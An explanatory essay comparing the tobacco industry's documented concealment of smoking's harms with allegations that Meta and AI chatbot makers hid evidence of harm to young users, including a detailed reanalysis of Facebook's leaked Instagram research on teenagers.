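# Hidden harms at social media and AI companies: the tobacco comparison and what it says about warnings of AI catastrophe

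## What tobacco companies did and how to tell a similar case

Critics of technology companies often compare them with cigarette makers. They say the companies learned from their own research that their products were hurting people, and told the public otherwise. They have made this accusation mainly against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over teenagers' use of those services and over its chatbots, and more recently against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google, over chatbot users who were at risk of harm. Judging the accusation requires knowing who at the cigarette companies knew what, in which year, and what the companies were telling smokers at the time.

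### The tobacco record

In 1950, researchers published the first solid evidence that smoking damages health, according to *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, a paper on how industries cast doubt on research. Three years later, the presidents of five American cigarette companies met to plan a response and jointly hired a public relations firm. They also agreed that no company would try to win customers by claiming its own brand was, in the firm's words, "less likely to cause you-know-what", according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009).

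On January 4, 1954, the companies and several growers' and warehouse associations ran a full-page newspaper advertisement headed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". According to an archived copy of the text, *TIRC Announced*, it ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million Americans. The sponsors wrote that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, and that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to pay for research through a new joint committee, with an advisory board of scientists with no stake in the industry.

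Some of this was arguable in 1954. Judge Gladys Kessler's trial opinion in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006) dated the scientific consensus to the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. But she also found that the companies began denying a link between smoking and disease in the 1950s "Even Though Their Internal Documents Recognized Its Existence". They kept calling the question open for more than forty years.

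Few people inside the companies seem to have doubted that smoking causes disease. William Farone, a scientist whom Philip Morris hired in 1976 to help develop a less hazardous cigarette, testified that in eighteen years he never talked with a scientist there who said that smoking did not cause disease. He said executives discussed how to respond to the evidence and did not dispute it. In 1977 a company lawyer warned the president of Philip Morris that a research project sponsored by several manufacturers had concluded that cigarette smoke causes emphysema. The head of public relations at the Tobacco Institute, a trade body set up by the manufacturers, admitted to the institute's president that they might one day face a finding "that we are making false or misleading statements". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit took all of these examples from the trial evidence.

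In 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies swore before Congress that nicotine was not addictive. Mars and Ling, who traced how definitions of addiction changed, ask whether the executives were lying and what they meant by "addictive". Brown & Williamson, one of the seven companies, had fired Jeffrey Wigand as its head of research in 1993. He gave evidence in a Mississippi lawsuit in 1995, and in a CBS television interview that aired in February 1996 he accused the company's former chief executive, one of the seven who had testified, of perjury. A company can respond to a dismissed employee by attacking his motives, but it has a harder time explaining away its own memoranda, millions of which were about to become public.

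In November 1998 the four largest US tobacco companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the attorneys general of 46 states. The states had sued to recover the costs of treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The companies agreed to pay at least $206 billion over the first 25 years and accepted limits on their marketing, without admitting liability. Internal papers from this and other lawsuits went into a public archive at the University of California, San Francisco, which now holds more than 19 million documents. The Justice Department later announced that Philip Morris, its parent company Altria and R.J. Reynolds had agreed to pay $6.25 million to support public access to such papers.

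The federal government brought its own suit in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law aimed at organised crime that also allows civil suits. As the Justice Department's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records, the companies asked for a jury but did not get one, so Judge Kessler decided the facts herself. Over nine months she heard 84 witnesses in person, took written testimony from 162 and admitted almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006 she held the companies liable for a scheme to defraud smokers. She found that they had falsely denied that smoking causes disease, that nicotine is addictive, that they designed cigarettes to sustain addiction, that they marketed to the young and that secondhand smoke is harmful. They had also falsely sold "light" cigarettes as less dangerous, and had suppressed documents and research on all these subjects. The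 appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

The penalty was mild compared with the findings. During the trial, the appeals court had ruled that RICO did not let the government take the companies' past profits, so the penalty consisted mostly of orders about future conduct, including an order to publish corrections. Simpson and Burton (2022) report in *The Lingering Effects of Misinformation* that eleven years passed before the corrections ran, and that the companies' appeals had weakened the wording. Burton and three co-authors questioned more than 600 people when the corrections began running as advertisements in November 2017, and again the following June. Only a fifth had come across any of the advertisements, and their beliefs about smoking had not changed. Notices went up in around 200,000 shops in 2023 and had to stay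 up until June 2025, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

### Four tests, and how nicotine meets them

Many industries look a little like tobacco from a distance. Engstrom and Rabin (2021), in *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation*, compared cigarettes with prescription opioids, another addictive product with an enormous death toll, and argue that the surface similarities hide many marked differences. If the comparison can mislead even there, it needs some discipline before anyone applies it to an app or a chatbot. The tobacco record suggests four tests:

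1. The product does serious harm.
2. People inside the company know about the harm.
3. The company's public statements, or its silence, are at odds with what they know.
4. The company takes steps to keep the evidence back, for example by burying research or destroying documents.

In tobacco-type concealment, a company knows that its product causes serious harm and denies the harm, plays it down or keeps the evidence from those who need it. Cigarette makers both misled the public and withheld evidence, but either is enough if the company knows of the harm.

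Nicotine is the clearest example. Its harm is addiction, which keeps people smoking when they would rather stop. According to Simpson and Burton, tobacco kills more than 480,000 people a year in the United States. There is evidence that the companies knew nicotine was addictive. In a confidential 1963 memorandum, Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1974 a Philip Morris scientist told the company's president that calling smoking a habit was not adequate.

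In public, the industry continued to deny or play down addiction. A 1982 Tobacco Institute press release likened the smoker's "attachment" to the kind people feel for tennis, jogging, candy and hamburgers. An institute official said on television in 1994 that there was "no chemical addiction" to nicotine. The chief executive of Philip Morris testified in 1997 that cigarettes, if they were habit-forming at all, were much more like Gummi Bears. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) notes that in 2000 Philip Morris became the first major tobacco company to admit that nicotine is addictive. Brown & Williamson's lawyer had written that it was addictive thirty-seven years earlier.

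Kessler found that the companies "concealed and suppressed research data and other evidence that nicotine is addictive", in a passage that the American Lung Association quotes. In 1981, a Philip Morris executive wrote in an article that cigarettes are more than habit-forming, because the body builds up a requirement for them. Several industry lawyers were dismayed that the article had appeared, but none of them disagreed with it.

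The companies had a fairly good defence. Scientists had changed their definition of "addiction" over the years, and the companies argued that they had merely kept to an older, narrower one and that the government was treating a disagreement over a word as fraud. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument. The trial judge had found a concerted effort to mislead people about how hard it is to quit, and industry representatives had testified that nicotine did not cause addiction "or dependence", which left little room for ambiguity. The appeals court added that a half-truth can be fraud if the speaker means it to create a false belief.

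### Who has to know

The test of knowledge needs the most care, because people in the same company can know different things. In a large firm, a junior researcher's memo can contradict a chief executive's speech without anybody having lied. To decide whether a company meant to deceive, the appeals judges looked at the state of mind of the officers who made, ordered or approved the statement. They doubted that a court could establish the company's intent by adding together what many employees knew.

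Direct proof of what someone knew is rare, but the tobacco case had some. In a 1971 television interview, the president of Philip Morris denied that cigarettes posed a risk to pregnant women or their babies, two years after his head of research had given him information that contradicted this. More often, the court had to infer knowledge, which it said it could do when company research established a fact, a series of internal memoranda acknowledged it, and a senior official then publicly stated the opposite. The official need not have received the memoranda personally, because such widespread knowledge would at least make the statement reckless, and recklessness about the truth was enough.

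The judges considered what the companies themselves knew, even though the companies pointed out that there was no scientific consensus on secondhand smoke until 1986 and that some scientists had doubts even later. For example, the Tobacco Institute publicly dismissed a 1981 study linking secondhand smoke to lung cancer, claiming it contained a statistical error. Industry consultants had told the institute's members that the institute knew there was no such error and that the study was correct.

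Sometimes the companies knew much more than anyone else. Smokers who switch to low-tar cigarettes tend to puff more often and inhale more deeply, mostly without noticing, and so take in as much tar as before. For some time the manufacturers understood this better than public health officials did, and Farone testified that his supervisors at Philip Morris tried to restrict any public acknowledgment of it. This is probably the clearest example of the problem, because smokers who wanted to protect their health depended on the manufacturers for a fact that hardly anyone else had.

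### What each kind of evidence can prove

Much of the evidence about technology companies comes from lawsuits, as the tobacco evidence did, and its strength varies. The strongest evidence is usually an authenticated document, meaning one whose origin the company concedes or a court has accepted. Companies hand over such documents in discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give the other its relevant internal papers. The 1963 nicotine memorandum proves that a senior lawyer at Brown & Williamson held that view at the time, but by itself it does not prove that the view was right or that the chief executive shared it. Establishing those points took hundreds of documents from several companies and several decades.

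A passage quoted by an opposing lawyer is weaker evidence than the whole document, even if the quotation is accurate. The lawyer chose it to help win the case, and the next paragraph may qualify it or report that someone fixed the problem. Before the tobacco trial, the government filed 2,543 pages of proposed findings, and the companies filed their own. Someone who read only one set would have had a partial view of the record. Until the whole document is public, readers can know that someone wrote the quoted words but can't be fully sure what they meant.

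An allegation in a complaint doesn't prove that what it describes happened. *The Alleged Racketeering Acts*, a court appendix from the tobacco case, lists the publication of the Frank Statement as the government's first alleged act of fraud. The government proved much of what it alleged, but Judge Kessler found that it had failed to prove that the companies deliberately chose not to use feasible designs that would have made cigarettes less hazardous. Someone who had read only the complaint could not have told which claims would be proved.

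A jury finding carries more weight, since both sides could present evidence and question witnesses. In a civil case it generally means that the jurors thought a claim more likely true than not. But jurors seldom give reasons, and they answer only the legal questions put to them. A finding that a company was negligent may mean only that it should have known of a danger, not that it did. The size of an award is also a poor guide. In 2009 a Florida jury awarded $300 million to Lucinda Naugle, who had sued Philip Morris, and the award later shrank to a fraction of that. Kessler's judgment is unusually valuable because she wrote out her reasons, over 1,682 pages, and anyone can check them against the exhibits.

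A settlement without an admission is the weakest evidence about the facts. Innocent companies, like guilty ones, may settle because a trial is expensive and its outcome uncertain. The Master Settlement Agreement is strong evidence that the tobacco companies feared what juries would do, but it shows little about what they knew apart from the documents that came out around it. The same caution applies to the settlement Meta reached in 2026.

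Missing evidence can also mislead. In *Projects Lolita, Cosmic, Scum, Virile Female, etc*, the historian Robert Proctor catalogued about 2,000 named tobacco industry projects. He suspects the true number is far higher, because only those that surfaced in litigation are known. A company that nobody has sued can therefore look cleaner than one that has been through discovery. Documents also sometimes disappear. According to the Justice Department, Kessler fined Philip Morris $2.75 million before the trial, after eleven of its executives and officers broke an order to preserve documents.

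### Sincerity, and why the comparison matters for AI

A company is sincere about a risk if what it says matches what its decision-makers privately believe, even if they don't act well on that belief. Liggett, the smallest of the manufacturers in the federal case, broke with the others and admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive. It put disclosures on its packs and helped the authorities against its competitors, but it also went on selling discount cigarettes. The admission served Liggett's interests, since Kessler counted it among her reasons for imposing no injunction on the company. It was still sincere if Liggett's executives believed it, whatever their motive and despite the continued sales.

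Cigarette makers denied that their product was dangerous, whereas several AI companies publicly warn that advanced AI might cause mass death or escape human control. People dispute whether the companies mean it, partly because some suspect them of hiding harm their products are doing to users now. The four tests can show whether that suspicion is justified. They cannot settle on their own whether the warnings are sincere, because executives could hide harm to today's users and still believe what they say about the future. Judging sincerity would require the kind of evidence that discredited the tobacco companies' "open question" claim, which was what executives wrote to one another when they did not expect anyone else to read it.

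## Two views on whether technology companies did the same

Some people who helped build social media compare it with tobacco. Tim Kendall, Facebook's director of monetization until 2010, told Congress in 2020 that the company "took a page from Big Tobacco's playbook" and worked to make its service addictive from the outset, according to Slashdot's *Former Facebook Manager*. Senator Edward Markey called Instagram "that first childhood cigarette" at a Senate hearing in September 2021, according to Harty (2021) in *Facebook blasted by senators for following ‘Big Tobacco’s playbook’*. Jeffrey Wigand, the former research head at Brown & Williamson, also sees a likeness, though he has no inside knowledge of Meta. When he learned of the lawsuits in California, his first thought was that social media companies were using advertisements to addict children, writes Manor (2026) in *‘I always considered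 social media evil’*.

All three described a product that hooks young people. A company can sell a habit-forming product openly, as casinos do with slot machines. Concealment is a separate accusation, and Frances Haugen is the best-known person to make it.

### The case that the conduct is the same

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), came forward in 2021 with a large collection of internal documents. In *Statement of Frances Haugen*, her written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Haugen (2021) said the documents proved that Facebook had "repeatedly misled us about what its own research reveals" on children's safety and other subjects. She thought outsiders were in a worse position than they had been with tobacco. Independent scientists could test cigarette makers' claim that filters made smoking safer and show that it was false. But she said nobody outside Facebook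 could test the systems that choose what each person sees, because "only Facebook gets to look under the hood". She may have overstated the contrast a little, since outsiders can still study users, for example by paying people to stay off a platform and asking how they feel.

Facebook replied that Haugen had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision-point meeting with top executives, according to Engadget's *Facebook whistleblower hearing* (2021). That is a fair objection to her claims about what executives believed, but it does not discredit the documents. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said, "Facebook knows its products can be addictive and toxic to children."

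Thirty-three attorneys general sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had "repeatedly misled the public about the substantial dangers" of its platforms to make money (MediaPost, *States Sue Meta Over Social Media Addiction, Children's Privacy*). According to the Maine Attorney General's summary of the case, they alleged that Meta knew compulsive use led to depression, anxiety and lost sleep but kept assuring the public that Instagram was safe. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said in his office's *Bipartisan coalition of attorneys general file lawsuits against Meta* that the company had put profit before public health "just like Big Tobacco and vaping companies". If the states had proved all this, Meta would have met all four tests. But in August 2026 it agreed to pay $17 billion to settle with 47 states (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in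 landmark trial*, 2026). The settlement ended a trial over whether Meta had hidden or downplayed harm to minors (Law360, *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*).

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, give the fullest academic version of the argument, starting with the data companies hold. Most manufacturers have to decide to study what their product does to people, but social media companies already record what their users do, and their staff analyse those records every day to improve the product and make money. Moderators, for instance, see what kinds of harmful material appear and how often. Technology companies may therefore be more likely than most to come across harm in the ordinary course of business.

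A company may well fix a harmful product if the fix is cheap, or recall it if the company can survive the cost. If no remedy would preserve its profits, it has a reason to keep quiet, as asbestos companies did about lung disease and Exxon did about climate change. Technology companies can keep quiet fairly easily, because their scientists sign non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish.

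The companies can also shape what outside scientists find. They can publish favourable results and withhold the rest, give data to academics they choose, and fund people whose methods already suit them. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the social media papers in leading journals have ties to the industry, and that most of those ties are undisclosed.

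Even the choice of a statistical threshold can help a company. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value, a measure of how easily chance could have produced it, is below 0.05. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues point out that Meta used a looser limit of 0.1 in a study of benefits to well-being. In Meta's work with academics on the 2020 US election, researchers found that leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump. The result had a p-value of 0.015, which rose to 0.076 after a correction for testing many outcomes at once. The researchers therefore did not count it as significant, though it would have counted under the looser limit. The correction is good statistical practice, so the example doesn't show that anyone cheated, but it does show how much a finding can depend on the threshold researchers choose.

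They stress that none of these methods has to involve fraud. This makes their argument easier to believe but weakens the parallel with tobacco, because Judge Kessler found a deliberate scheme to defraud. They also accuse Meta of burying research outright. They think the leaked studies are probably a small part of what technology companies have suppressed, which may be true, though nobody outside the companies can check.

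### The Grey Hoodie paper

An earlier paper, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), made the comparison more cautiously. It asked whether technology companies were influencing academic research on AI ethics. Its title comes from Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris secretly looked for European scientists who might testify against limits on secondhand smoke. Drawing on the literature on tobacco, Abdalla and Abdalla wrote that the industry gave money to universities to look socially responsible, influence the universities' decisions, steer the questions that scientists asked, and find academics who would be useful to it. They then looked for signs that money from technology companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI, could serve the same purposes.

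They also traced the funding of computer science professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They found enough information about 33 professors who had published on the ethics of AI, and 19 of them had received grants or awards from a large technology company. Counting past jobs and fellowships during their training, 32 of the 33 had taken money from the industry. They could not classify another 16, so the true proportions may be lower.

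Abdalla and Abdalla do not say that technology companies meant to influence anyone. Only litigation revealed the tobacco companies' intentions, and in 2021 there were no comparable documents from technology companies. They also concede that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that a death from smoking is much easier to identify than damage from an algorithm. They chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because colleagues who read early drafts couldn't see how funding might sway research. A comparison chosen for its effect on readers deserves some suspicion, although the funding figures don't depend on it. More documents are available now, because Meta has handed over millions in lawsuits.

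### The case that the comparison fails

In 2021 Nick Clegg, a former British politician defending Facebook on television, called the tobacco comparison "profoundly false" and argued that people enjoy the apps. *Nick Clegg is no match for Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen*, in the Irish Times, replied that people had enjoyed cigarettes too.

Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) makes a better argument, based on the benefits of social media. Teenagers use it to keep up with friends and find support, and it may matter most to those who struggle to find a community elsewhere. If the same app helps some teenagers and hurts others, the people running it may honestly disagree about what to change. But benefits do not excuse silence about risks, just as drug companies have to disclose the side effects of even very useful medicines.

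Meta also disputes that social media harms adolescents. It reads a report by the US National Academies as showing that social media has no effect on adolescent mental health across the population. It adds that the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode fell from 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, while their use of social media held steady or rose. The fall weakens the case that phones caused the earlier rise in depression if the only evidence is that the two happened together. It does not prove the apps harmless, since many other things also changed after 2021.

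Several psychologists are sceptical too. In *The great rewiring*, a review of Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, Odgers (2024) described the claim that digital technology is causing an epidemic of mental illness as "not supported by science". Amy Orben reanalysed a study that linked screen time to depression and suicide, and told Scientific American that "the effects were actually tiny" (*Social Media Has Not Destroyed a Generation*). Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) complain of "overconfident, unevidenced claims" from Netflix, Substack and popular books. They were answering critics who had faulted their methods and objected that Meta helped to design one of their studies (*Why Three Studies by Vuorre and Przybylski Should Not Be Used*). These arguments are about how much harm social media does, and the sceptics could be right about that even if Meta had hidden everything it found.

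Another objection is that most of the leaked studies were surveys, which can record what teenagers think an app does to them but can't establish that they are right. Facebook's researchers had written on one slide that "we make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The company released two of the studies in September 2021 with notes in which it called some of its employees' headlines "myopic", according to Harty. Its head of safety, Antigone Davis, told senators that it was "not bombshell research" and that eight in ten teenagers described their experience of Instagram as positive or neutral. The limits of surveys are a good reason not to treat the slides as proof of harm, but they are a weaker defence on the question of what Meta knew, because somebody at the company believed the finding firmly enough to make it a headline. It is harder to say whether senior executives believed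 it too.

Meta's most frequent complaint is that its opponents quote selectively. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) quotes its spokesman Andy Stone as saying that one set of allegations relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". On its page *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, Meta argues that the full exchanges generally show employees discussing hard problems candidly. This could well be true of many of the exchanges, since a company that punished frank emails would learn less about its own faults. The documents behind the filing that Stone criticised were not public at the time.

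Lawyers have also noted that a cigarette harms the smoker through what the manufacturer put in it, whereas most of what people see on Instagram comes from other users. Section 230, a provision of US law, generally protects websites from being sued over their users' posts, so the families and states suing Meta concentrated on design, such as feeds that never end and videos that play automatically. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), argues that nobody would get hooked on an Instagram with all those features if every post were a video of paint drying, so the harm must come from the content. His example shows that design needs content to do damage, but not that design is harmless, because Meta's ranking system selects which of millions of posts a teenager sees.

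The law professor Eric Goldman also thinks the line between design and content is "illusory". In *Comments on the Jury Verdict*, written after a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in March 2026, Goldman (2026) also questions whether social media caused the harm to the young woman who sued. She had suffered a great deal of trauma, and there was some evidence that social media had helped her cope. He expects most other plaintiffs to have similar histories. He adds that users who benefit from the services were not represented at the trial, though they will have to live with any changes.

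### Where the two views part

People who argue about the comparison often confuse how a company behaved with how much harm its product does. In 2026 Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said she would rather have her children smoke than let them stay on social media alone. ASH's *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (2026), a response from a British anti-smoking charity, notes that tobacco kills nearly two-thirds of its long-term users and argues that ranking the two harms is unhelpful. The charity still sees a parallel in how both industries lobby against regulation. But lobbying is different from concealing harm, and many honest companies do it.

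How a company behaved is a separate question from how much harm its product does. A company that hid evidence of a harm that later turned out to be small would have deceived people, but this would fall short of tobacco-type concealment, which requires a serious harm. A company might also sell something deadly and say so, as cigarette makers now do on every packet. Masnick holds a mixed view. He thinks Mark Zuckerberg deserves "zero benefit of the doubt", but he regards the verdicts against Meta as dangerous.

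The dispute over the leaked research is mainly about conduct. Haugen and the attorneys general treat the research as a warning that executives understood and ignored. Meta treats it as a collection of opinions from teenagers, most of whom were content, though Davis's own figure implies that two in ten were not.

A small average effect does not settle the separate question of whether the harm is real. Suppose 1,000 teenagers join a platform, and 20 of them lose 10 points each on a scale of well-being while the other 980 gain 0.3 points each. The losses add up to 200 points and the gains to 294, so the average teenager is slightly better off even though 20 are seriously harmed. These numbers are invented, but they show how Orben could be right about the average effect and some parents could still be right that their own children were harmed.

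The two sides contradict each other on whether Meta suppressed research. Meta denies blocking or altering findings about teenagers' safety, and says that since 2022 it has approved roughly three dozen studies on social issues related to young people, though approved studies aren't necessarily published. If Meta did withhold results, outside scientists may have underestimated the harm because they lacked the best data. But an unpublished study might also have found no harm, so critics can't treat missing research as evidence of harm.

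The comparison with chatbot makers is newer and has less evidence behind it. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues expect "much the same" from AI companies as from tobacco and oil companies. Their example is Timnit Gebru, a researcher who they say lost her job at Google after refusing to retract work on problems with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. One dismissal doesn't establish a pattern, and it isn't evidence of what the companies knew about users at risk.

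In two respects, though, the argument may fit chatbots better than Instagram. A chatbot company can keep a record of what a distressed user typed and what the chatbot replied, so it could have direct evidence of harm. The company's own product also writes the replies, which makes it harder for the company to blame other users' posts. But chatbots have been in wide use for only a few years, whereas cigarette makers kept up their denials for more than forty.

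## What Facebook's research on teenagers found and what the company said

Facebook's research on teenagers became public through Frances Haugen, who, according to DW, was a data scientist in the company's civic integrity unit. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* reports that she secretly copied tens of thousands of internal documents before she left in May 2021. She wanted to take enough documents that nobody could doubt they were genuine, according to Axios' *Facebook whistleblower's moment* (2021).

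She gave documents to Congress and to the Wall Street Journal, which based a series of articles on them. Her lawyers also filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Because securities law protects investors, the complaints accused Facebook of misleading its shareholders and the public, including about harm to children. One complaint alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had misled Congress in March 2021. Two years later the SEC had taken no action, according to *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a Harvard working paper.

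Haugen revealed her name on television on October 3, 2021, and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. "I believe that Facebook's products harm children," she said. A Facebook spokesman, Andy Stone, replied on Twitter that she "did not work on child safety or Instagram", according to NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think*. CNN's *We need to admit reality, Facebook whistleblower says* (2021) quotes Haugen saying that "no one at Facebook is malevolent, but the incentives are misaligned". That is a milder charge than the one Judge Kessler upheld against the cigarette makers.

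The Harvard paper lists 19 internal studies in the documents on teenagers that went to the SEC, ranging from visits to 13 families to a survey of about 100,000 people. Most of the argument has been about two slide decks from the autumn of 2019. Facebook released both on September 29, 2021, with a note on almost every slide, and the Journal published six documents later that day, including the two decks, according to 9to5Mac.

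### The two slide decks

Facebook's staff shared the deck "Hard Life Moments" internally in November 2019. It reports on a survey of 22,410 Instagram users aged 13 and over in the United States, Japan, Brazil, Indonesia, Turkey and India. Each person first answered six yes-or-no questions, drawn at random from a list of 22, about whether they had gone through a particular difficulty in the past 30 days, such as loneliness or unhappiness with their body. These questions did not mention Instagram. Anyone who answered yes at least once then got follow-up questions about one of the difficulties they had reported. They rated how bad it was and could say that Instagram had made it a lot better, a little better, no different, a little worse or a lot worse.

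The researchers titled one slide "Instagram is more likely to make things better than worse" and the next "But, we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls", according to Marsden's (2021) list of slide titles in *The Facebook Files on Instagram harms*.

For the other deck, "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive" (October 2019), Facebook's researchers held two-hour focus groups in Los Angeles and London with 40 teenagers aged 13 to 17, and made follow-up calls to eight of them. They recruited mainly teenagers who were struggling with problems such as body image, low mood or loneliness. They also ran an online survey of 2,503 teenagers who used Instagram at least monthly, 1,221 in the United States and 1,282 in the United Kingdom, according to *Research on Instagram and teens*, a summary of the leaked studies by the campaign group Fairplay.

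Facebook asked the teenagers to tick which of twelve feelings they had had in the past month, including "Feeling like you wanted to kill yourself". It then asked those who ticked any whether any of these feelings had started on Instagram. The sample included only Instagram users. It was not random, because Facebook could reach only people whose email addresses were up to date.

Another much-quoted slide from the focus groups read: "Teens blame Instagram for increases in the rate of anxiety and depression". The researchers added that this was "unprompted" and consistent across all the groups. But Facebook pointed out in its notes that the discussion guide told moderators to ask how social media could make someone's mental health worse. Some teenagers may well have raised the subject first, but it is hard to give "unprompted" much weight when the researchers had chosen most of the participants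 for their difficulties and planned to ask about the harm.

### From 22,410 users to one in three girls

Facebook disclosed in its notes that the body image figure came from fewer than 150 teenage girls across the six countries, who answered the questions about body image and Instagram. The survey started with 22,410 people, but only some of them rated how bad their difficulty was: more than 10,000 adults and fewer than 4,000 teenagers. Those teenagers included boys, and each answered about only one difficulty.

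Of those girls, 22% said Instagram made them feel better about their body image and 45.5% said it made no difference, according to *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, a rebuttal by Facebook's head of research (Raychoudhury, 2021). The other 32.5% said it made things worse. Even in a full group of 150, that would be only 49 girls. Facebook did not pick the girls at random, but if it had picked 150 that way, the true share could still easily have been anywhere from about 25% to 40%.

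The other well-known figures also describe smaller groups than their headlines suggest:

| Headline figure | Whom the percentage describes | How many people |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram makes body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls | Girls who reported a body image problem in the past 30 days | Fewer than 150 girls |
| It makes eating issues worse for 17% of teen girls | Girls who reported eating issues | Facebook gave no number |
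| It makes thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse for 13.5% of teen girls | Girls who reported such thoughts | Some of the fewer than 200 people, of all ages, who answered on this subject |
| 6% of US and 13% of UK teens trace the wish to kill themselves to Instagram | Teenagers who reported that wish, leaving out those who said none of their bad feelings began on Instagram | 16 people traced it to Instagram |

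Science News Explores' *Did Facebook put Instagram profits ahead of teen safety?* is among the accounts that report the 17% correctly, as about one in six of the girls who had eating issues. The 13.5% is the weakest of the three figures for girls, because it would represent fewer than 27 people even if everyone who answered about suicide and self-injury had been a teenage girl, and many respondents were adults.

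Facebook's researchers miscalculated the 6% and 13% figures, which come from the Deep Dive survey. They left out everyone who had ticked a feeling on the list but said none of their feelings had started on Instagram. Facebook later estimated that this error alone roughly doubled the percentages. The same error affects the finding, also reported in the Journal, that more than 40% of the users who felt "unattractive" said the feeling began on the app.

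Facebook's replacement figure, that only about 1% of the teenagers surveyed had suicidal thoughts they felt had started on Instagram, has a problem too. (Facebook's raw data counted 16 such people out of 2,605, which is 0.6%.) The percentage is low mainly because most of the 2,605 reported no suicidal thoughts, so it doesn't show how often suicidal teenagers blame Instagram, which is what their parents would want to know. Halving the slide's percentages suggests that around 3% do in the United States and 6% or 7% in the United Kingdom, but estimates based on sixteen people are not very reliable.

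"About 1%" is less reassuring than it sounds, because a small percentage of Instagram's teenage users can still be a lot of people. The Journal's article *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) reported that about 22 million American teenagers logged on to Instagram each day. If 0.6% of them had suicidal thoughts that they traced to the app, that would be more than 130,000 teenagers. This figure is only illustrative, because the survey was far too small and unrepresentative to support such a projection.

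### What Facebook's correction changes

Facebook was right that the survey found one in three girls who already had body image problems, not one in three of all girls, thought Instagram made those problems worse. Facebook's own researchers were the first to leave out this qualification, in the title of their slide. One of Haugen's complaints to the SEC stated that "13.5% of teen girls" on Instagram said it made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse, again without the qualification. NPR (2021) then reported the 13.5% figure as a share of British teenage girls, although the United Kingdom was not among the six countries in that survey. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) still gave the one-in-three figure without saying that it came from a subgroup.

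The Journal was more careful than Raychoudhury suggested. It described the slide as summarising research "about teen girls who experience the issues", and introduced the 6% and 13% figures with the words "among teens who reported suicidal thoughts".

Fairplay's summary lists body image issues among the difficulties that more than half of all the users surveyed had experienced. If that was also true of the teenage girls, about one in six of them had a body image problem and thought Instagram made it worse. This corrected figure is half the famous one, but it still represents a lot of girls.

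The correction doesn't affect other studies that Haugen copied, because Facebook didn't first select people who had a problem. In early 2021 its researchers reported on a survey of 50,590 people in ten countries. Among teenage girls, 37% said they often or always saw posts on Instagram that made them feel worse about their bodies or appearance, and 48% said they often or always compared their appearance with other people's. In an earlier survey of 36,000 teenagers in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, 37% of girls said other people's posts often or very often made them feel worse about their looks. Raychoudhury didn't mention either survey in her rebuttal.

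These larger surveys weaken the claim that the whole concern came from a misread slide about 150 girls, but they don't prove that Instagram caused the harm. In the ten-country survey, 32% of teenage girls also said they felt bad about their appearance independently of Instagram, and 23% of all users often or always saw posts that made them feel *better* about their bodies.

### Better on eleven issues out of twelve

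Facebook's main defence was that the same research favoured Instagram. On 11 of the 12 issues on the slide, Raychoudhury wrote, more of the girls who had the problem said that Instagram made it better than said it made it worse. Body image was the exception. Among boys, all 12 issues came out in Instagram's favour. She gave these figures for girls:

| Problem in the past month | Better | No difference | Worse |
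|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |

Among girls who had struggled with suicidal thoughts and self-harm, 38% said that Instagram helped, nearly three times the 13.5% who said that it made things worse. Most coverage of the 13.5% figure left out this comparison. Both figures are based on the girls' own reports, so anyone who believes one should presumably believe the other.

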